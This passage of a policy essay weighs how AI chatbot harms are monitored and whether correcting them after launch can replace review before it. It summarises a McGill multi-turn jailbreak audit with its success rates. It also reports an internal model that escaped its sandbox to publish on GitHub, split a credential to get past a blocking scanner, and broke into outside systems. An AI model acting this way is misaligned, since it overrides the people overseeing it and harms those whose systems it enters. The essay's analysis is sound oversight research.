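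To test the alerts, researchers created more than a dozen new accounts for imaginary teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. The testers, posing as the teenagers, talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. Two other accounts, which testers used for weeks, produced four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure, another came three days after, and the other two came within an hour of testing on those subjects. Neither of these last two gave the time of the conversation, which would have made it harder for a parent to know what had happened.

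The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that linking accounts takes several hours to take effect and that the researchers may have started too soon (Maxwell, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*). The institute replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the required time and still produced no alerts.

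OpenAI's explanation weakens the result but doesn't refute it. If 12 working accounts produce no alerts, we can be 95% confident that such conversations trigger an alert less than about 22% of the time. If only six of the accounts were ready, that limit rises to about 39%. Either rate would be poor for explicit talk of suicide. But the institute hasn't said how many accounts were ready, and the new accounts differed from the old ones in more than their history. For instance, the new ones were free, while at least some of the old ones were paid. The evidence therefore supports the claim that alerts are unreliable better than it supports the explanation for why.

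The dispute also led OpenAI to update a help page to explain that alerts start working about three hours after a parent links an account. Parents who linked an account during a crisis would have needed to know about the delay.

Comparing answers before and after launch has its own weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain every difference. The researchers also didn't measure how often their reviewers agreed with each other. If a test checks which answers include a hotline, a chatbot can score well by offering one indiscriminately. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of those prompts needed them.

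A separate test checked whether ChatGPT would detect a child who had registered as an adult. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle school homework and puberty from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but never switched an account to the teen version. This is good evidence that age prediction can miss an obvious case, though a week may be too short to test a system that also uses long-term habits.

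### The McGill audit of four chatbots

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) examines how easily a determined user could get harmful answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The researchers, at McGill University in Montreal, tested in English and French for six kinds of harm covered by a Canadian bill, including self-harm by children, bullying and incitement to violence.

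An AI model played the attacker, beginning each conversation harmlessly and moving step by step toward a harmful request over up to 20 turns. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and specifically it met the request, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any answer scored at least 0.75. They tested three of the products both in the public app and through the interface that other developers use, with 60 conversations for each version.

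| Product | Successful attacks through the developer interface | Successful attacks in the public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | (no public interface) | 5% |

Of 420 attacks, 145 (35%) succeeded. The attacker was trying hard to get around the safeguards, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. The successes varied in seriousness. Some produced only a pointer to a tool for making fake nude images, while others gave details of self-harm that someone could have acted on.

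The large differences between products are the audit's most useful result. All four faced the same attacker and judge, so Claude's low rate of harmful answers shows that a company can make a chatbot much harder to misuse in this way. Meta AI's low rate is less impressive because its filter blocked 87% of conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message. The audit counted harmful answers but not needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would have received the best score.

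We also can't attribute all of the ChatGPT app's advantage over the developer interface to the app itself, since the app mostly used a different model. Steel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn against relying on a single test. When they repeated the same attack on the same product, some attempts succeeded and others failed in 27% of cases.

A new release can change the results too. Google replaced one Gemini model during the audit, and the researchers reran the attacks through the developer interface. The overall success rate hardly changed, from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and successful bullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but changes this large are a good reason to repeat outside tests after every major release.

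None of the four companies seems to have replied publicly to the audit. The audit also provides little evidence about monitoring itself, because the researchers couldn't see whether anyone at the companies noticed the 420 conversations that escalated toward serious harm.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who meet certain conditions can get public data, such as posts and view counts, from very large platforms in a form they can analyze. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply for data that isn't public.

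For the second route, a researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU and that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, then sends the platform a request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make them.

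This could let researchers check a company's claims directly, for example by labeling a sample of posts that its classifier had approved. But the process is slow, and companies have resisted giving researchers access to even public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

OpenAI will also have to provide access to ChatGPT data once its new duties begin. Most chats are private, so public data would reveal little and the second route matters more. Researchers might ask for a classifier's error rates without asking to read anyone's conversations. How far such requests can go is uncertain, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI could argue that some chatbot data falls outside that service.

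### Incident databases and court records

Anyone can consult public databases of harm involving AI. Volunteers and researchers run the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from news reports. These databases can reveal kinds of harm that no company has announced, and they keep a record of cases that people might otherwise forget.

They can't show how common a harm is, because

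recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody reports

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in one year and journalists report 1% of them. The next year, only 500 happen, but a famous lawsuit draws attention to the subject and journalists report 4%. The database gains 10 entries in the first year and 20 in the second, even though the harm fell by half. Coverage is also uneven. Deaths and incidents at well-known companies attract more attention than a user's dependence on a little-known app, and cases in languages that journalists and volunteers don't read are easy to miss.

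Courts can force a company to produce records that it would not otherwise publish. A lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents made public how many of his messages OpenAI's software had flagged, and the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases has refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, despite its privacy objections. The publishers' lawyers can use those chats only for the case, so the order doesn't help researchers who study harm.

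Court records show in detail what a company knew about one person. But they come years after the harm, and each side chooses the evidence that helps it. A case may also end before the evidence becomes public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, which normally pauses lawsuits against a company.

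### Linking incidents to use

All these checks would be more informative if someone could combine them. Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments link information on where companies have built AI models into their products, what people use those products for, and what harm follows.

Linking incident reports to data on use makes them easier to interpret. Suppose a database lists 30 mental health crises among one chatbot's 300 million users and 10 among another's 20 million. The second chatbot has fewer crises, but its rate is five times as high, at one in 2 million users compared with one in 10 million. Data on use might then show that people mostly turn to the second chatbot for companionship, and investigators could look at whether its design or its users' existing troubles explain the difference.

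Governments could start cheaply by collecting cases from public sources. Later, they could set up an ombudsman to take reports of harm from the public, and require companies to report major incidents and basic usage figures. Stein and colleagues prefer this gradual approach because officials have to learn which data is worth requesting. They point to transport, where accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. The comparison has limits because a harmful conversation, unlike a plane crash, may leave no public trace.

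Privacy is the most serious objection, because a government that can see what people ask chatbots could misuse that knowledge. Calculating a rate requires only totals, which reveal little about anyone. But to find out whether a chatbot contributed to a particular crisis, investigators would need the conversation itself. They could ask the person or the family for it, as accident investigators ask survivors what happened.

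The proposal would also cost money, and the industry is the obvious source. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring that companies pay for can be poor without the right incentives. A levy that a regulator collects and distributes would at least prevent each company from choosing its own examiner.

Companies can also object that the data would expose trade secrets. Competitors could use figures on which industries or regions use a model to find customers. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing some of this data could encourage useful competition, and that complete secrecy has led to conflicts between business interests and public safety in other industries. The objection is reasonable to some extent for detailed sales data but has very little merit for serious incidents, since knowing how many users were hospitalized would do little to help a competitor improve its chatbot. Detailed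 descriptions of misuse are riskier to publish because they could teach other people the same methods. A regulator could receive those descriptions in confidence and still publish the number of cases.

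## Whether correction after launch can replace review before it

OpenAI releases products in steps and learns from their use, a strategy it calls "iterative deployment." OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this strategy to a change in how the company expects AI to develop. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it expected AI to leap suddenly to human-level ability, so it treated even weak models with great caution. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," and releasing models early also gives society time to adapt.

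OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. OpenAI doesn't argue that correction after launch can replace review, but any company that skips or shortens a review because it can fix problems later is relying on that claim.

### The case for launching and correcting

The argument has five premises:

1. Real use reveals harms that tests can't.
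2. Early harms are small and reversible.
3. The company will see them.
4. It will act.
5. The repair will come in time.

The best evidence that tests miss problems comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the company's first internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on the public code site GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it later. Earlier models usually gave up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's tests hadn't shown that this one would keep trying.

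However, the model was in limited, monitored use inside the company. The episode is therefore much better evidence for small, closely watched trials than for public launches. Tests before launch could also have found some harms that users discovered. For example, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy more than two years before OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o.

Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the main reason to expect early harms to be small. Gradual release lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low." A fault in a weak model may teach a company how to prevent a worse fault in a strong one. But a harm that is small for society can be devastating for one person, and a weak model with hundreds of millions of users can hurt many people. Small harms can also be irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission,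 but other programmers had already seen the technique and used it. That did no damage, but stolen data could spread the same way.

An AI provider that runs its own models is well placed to see harm. After the sandbox escape, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behavior and missed only low-severity actions. But OpenAI designed the monitor for a kind of failure it had already seen. In early 2025, OpenAI wasn't searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of delusion, and it learned of the problem from users' emails.

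Some evidence suggests that OpenAI will act. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model, and in September 2026 it halted the rollout of an advanced model over safety concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). But the public didn't have either model yet. Taking away a popular product is harder, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it.

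Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects that OpenAI's account of its approach favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company with that standard of proof would act late even if it saw every harm. Competition adds pressure to release models quickly. In November 2026, Altman himself called the race between AI companies "a bad thing" and said the moment called for more caution (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

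Software has an advantage in repairs because a company can replace a model for every user in about a day. In a talk at Stanford, Altman said that OpenAI ships imperfect products but has "a very tight feedback loop" (STVP's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024)). Correction after launch works well when a chatbot formats tables badly, but it worked poorly for Grok, which made millions of sexualized images before X restricted it.

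Correction also requires several steps to succeed in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a company notices 90% of serious harms, acts on 90% of those it notices, and repairs in time 90% of those it acts on. It then repairs only about 73% of serious harms in time, although each step looks reliable.

### The case for reviewing first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a regulator modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. It could require tests and audits of AI models and block or reverse their release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. The case for review of this kind has four premises:

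1. Serious harms can be foreseen.
2. Users shouldn't bear the risk of discovering them.
3. Companies act late once a product earns money.
4. Delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

The history of medicines strongly supports the idea that review before launch can prevent serious harm. In 1937, the American company Massengill sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous solvent. A basic safety test would have revealed the danger. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) reports that the company had checked the taste, color and labeling but not the toxicity, and that at least 107 people died.

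Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the information about its safety was conflicting. The drug caused severe birth defects, but she didn't have to predict them to refuse it. If a company has to show that its product is safe, a review can prevent even a harm that nobody has foreseen.

Review before launch is harder to apply to AI, because a chatbot has so many uses. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, give the example of two AI systems interacting with unexpected consequences. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A reviewer who waited for data about every use of a chatbot, as Kelsey waited for better data about one drug, would never approve it.

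The second premise is about fairness. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are in one, and doctors watch them for side effects, but people who used ChatGPT during the sycophantic release didn't know they were helping OpenAI find a fault. Other people harmed by AI weren't users at all. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and into government systems. Altman described the break-ins as learning experiences, according to 凤凰网科技, but the victims hadn't agreed to take part.

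One reply is that testing can also harm outsiders. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Another reply is that adults may want to accept a risk in return for a useful product. Altman says people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, though not catastrophic ones. This is a good reply for informed adults, but not for children or for people whose photographs are uploaded by strangers.

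The claim that companies act late has support from other industries. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of a new technology tend to reach particular people immediately, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread widely. By the time regulators respond, businesses that depend on the technology are ready to defend it. However, harm can cost a company money through lawsuits and lost customers, which gives it a reason to act quickly, but mostly when the harm is public and people can trace it to the product.

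Whether delay is worth its cost depends on the product. Let p be the chance of a serious fault, q the chance that review finds it, H the harm it would do before the company corrected it, b the product's benefit per day, and d the days of delay. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, it is worth doing if

p × q × H > b × d

Suppose, again using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of a fault that would do $2 billion of harm, and a 30-day review would find it half the time. The review prevents $50 million of harm on average. If the product is worth $1 million a day to its users, the delay costs them $30 million, so the review is worthwhile. But if monitoring would limit the harm to $200 million, the review prevents only $5 million and isn't worth the delay. A company therefore needs less review if it can show that it corrects faults well.

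Defenders of early release have three main replies:

- **Lost benefits.** Altman expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, and wouldn't give that up to prevent every hack and scam. This is a strong argument against banning AI, but a 30-day review costs only 30 days of benefits. It should be faster when the benefits are urgent, such as for a tool that warns patients about dangerous combinations of medicines.
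- **Unforeseeable uses.** These are a good reason to monitor the product as well, but not to skip tests for the harms people have thought of.
- **The advantage to large firms.** A $2 million review is trivial for Google and could bankrupt a startup. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring less of products with few users, unless the product is dangerous even in a few hands. A common rule can also help careful companies, which otherwise lose ground to rivals that launch without a review.

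### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects, but hard to change by the time they are clear. The British scholar David Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). In 1908, for example, engineers could easily have changed the design of the car, but nobody could predict what mass driving would do to the air. Today the effects are obvious, but whole cities depend on cars.

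Harms are hard to predict in a review before launch, but waiting to correct them until after launch is also difficult because the product is harder to change by then. Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He meant decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover, do little damage, and are quick and cheap to undo.

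Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this advice still requires prediction. Staying able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. For example, an AI provider could keep its previous model ready for a week or, at greater cost, for a year. To choose, it has to guess how long a fault might take to appear. Croy concludes that we can usually predict to some degree, and should use whatever knowledge we have. This seems right, so even a company that plans to rely on correction has to do some review first.

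Parson finds the dilemma real but not hopeless. Civil aviation has become very safe, although engineers can't calculate every way an aircraft might fail. Airlines and manufacturers are technically competent and build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict control. Parson considers risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology with many uses. Chatbots and social media feeds are such technologies. A company can change the software overnight, but by the time it does, users may have formed attachments to it and the company may depend on the revenue.

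### What Vioxx shows about surveillance

Regulators of medicines use both review and correction. Companies test a drug before approval, and doctors and regulators watch for side effects afterward. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious effects that the earlier trials missed, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Some effects appear only when a more varied group of people takes a drug for longer. *Getting It Right* notes that researchers sometimes face pressure to measure a substitute for the outcome that matters, which allows a smaller trial but reveals less about safety.

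Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how slow the second stage can be. The main dates are in Coca and colleagues and in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approved Vioxx |
| June 2000 | The FDA received a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller |
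| February 2001 | The FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems |
| April 2002 | Merck added a warning to the label |
| September 2004 | A new trial found more heart attacks and strokes than with a placebo after 18 months, and Merck withdrew the drug |

More than four years passed between the first worrying trial of Vioxx and its withdrawal. At first, researchers attributed the difference in heart problems to the comparison drug, naproxen, which they thought might protect the heart. Scientists called for another safety trial, but the FDA didn't require one. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites a study, based on litigation documents, that accused Merck of manipulating trial data to play down the danger. Merck denied wrongdoing, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits without admitting fault.

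Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon British medical records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx. They identified 3,218 users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of differences between them that don't change over time, such as family history. This method would have detected the risk two years after launch. A second method, which compared the patients with similar users who had no such event, would have detected it after three years.

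The researchers knew which side effect to look for, so regulators at the time might have taken longer to find it. The size of the risk is also uncertain, since the increase over the whole period was 83% by the first method and 18% by the second. Even so, analyzing existing records could have answered a question that ordinary reporting left open for years. Doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and a heart attack in a 74-year-old doesn't look like a side effect. It can be just as easy to attribute a lonely chatbot user's crisis to something other than the chatbot.

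More than 80 million people took Vioxx. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that it might have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, based on applying the increase seen in the 2004 trial to everyone who took the drug. This figure is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly and the British records showed a clear increase only after three months of continuous use, but even a much lower number would be terrible.

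Software differs from drugs in several ways that weaken the comparison, and some of these differences favor correction after launch. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, whereas Merck couldn't repair a pill that someone had already swallowed. OpenAI also sees conversations as they happen, while a drug company has to wait for reports from doctors.

Other differences make software harder to supervise than drugs. A drug stays the same for years, so researchers can combine all the evidence about it, but GPT-4o changed so often that results for one version might not apply to the next. A drug has approved uses and doses, while people use the same chatbot for homework, companionship and medical advice. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, but an image generator can hurt someone who has never used it.

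### When correction is enough

The harm a faulty product does depends on how much it causes each day, how long the company takes to notice, decide and repair, and what remains afterward. Correction is therefore enough if the harm meets four conditions:

- **Visible:** the company will soon notice it.
- **Slow:** little harm will build up before the company can act.
- **Reversible:** the company can undo the damage already done.
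- **Cheap to stop:** the company loses little by stopping it, so it has no reason to hesitate.

"Slow" harm here means harm that spreads slowly, even if it appears quickly in each person. If a million people become dependent on a chatbot over the same six months, the company may see nothing for months and then find that the harm is already widespread. A staged release can slow the spread of harm, but it can't make the harm reversible.

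OpenAI reviews some of its gravest risks before launch. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated this ability "Critical," so the model needed stronger safeguards for release. An attack on a hospital's computers could do irreversible harm within hours, long before OpenAI corrected the model.

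Three cases show how the conditions work. The judgments in the table are rough, since the details of a product can change them.

| | Change to a social feed's ranking | Companion chatbot for teenagers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Slow | Yes, if few users get it at first | Only in a small trial | No |
| Reversible | Often | Often not | No |
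| Cheap to stop | At first | Not once users are attached | Impossible to stop |

A platform can give a new feed ranking to 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and switch back within minutes. That is enough for most small changes, as long as the platform measures more than how long people stay. In 2018, Facebook began favoring posts that were likely to get comments and be shared. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021 showed that staff had warned that this rewarded anger, and that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement. Facebook said that any ranking system can be exploited and that it had a team working on the problem. A platform should decide before the test which results would make it switch back, because agreeing will be harder once the new ranking is making money. It should also review a change before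 testing it on users if the likely harm is irreversible, as it could be if the change recommended more self-harm videos to teenagers.

Correction after launch is clearly not enough for a companion chatbot for teenagers. Dependence develops in private and can look like satisfaction in the company's data. The worst outcome is death, and even stopping the product can hurt users who think of it as a friend. But an ordinary review before launch would also miss effects that take months to appear. The best answer is something like a drug trial, in which teenagers and their parents give consent, clinicians check on the teenagers for six months, and a similar group goes without the chatbot. If 1,000 teenagers used it and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in a million users. The company would therefore have to enlarge the group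 gradually and keep monitoring after launch.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or see how people use them on private computers, although cloud companies that host the model may notice some misuse. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on review before publication. OpenAI says that a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify such a model, including by further training. Testers should try those changes, since a safeguard that someone can remove in an afternoon offers little protection. The developer can also offer the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. This would reveal some harms while the developer can still stop them, although people may behave differently once nobody is watching. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another prevents little harm, and a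 lighter review is reasonable.
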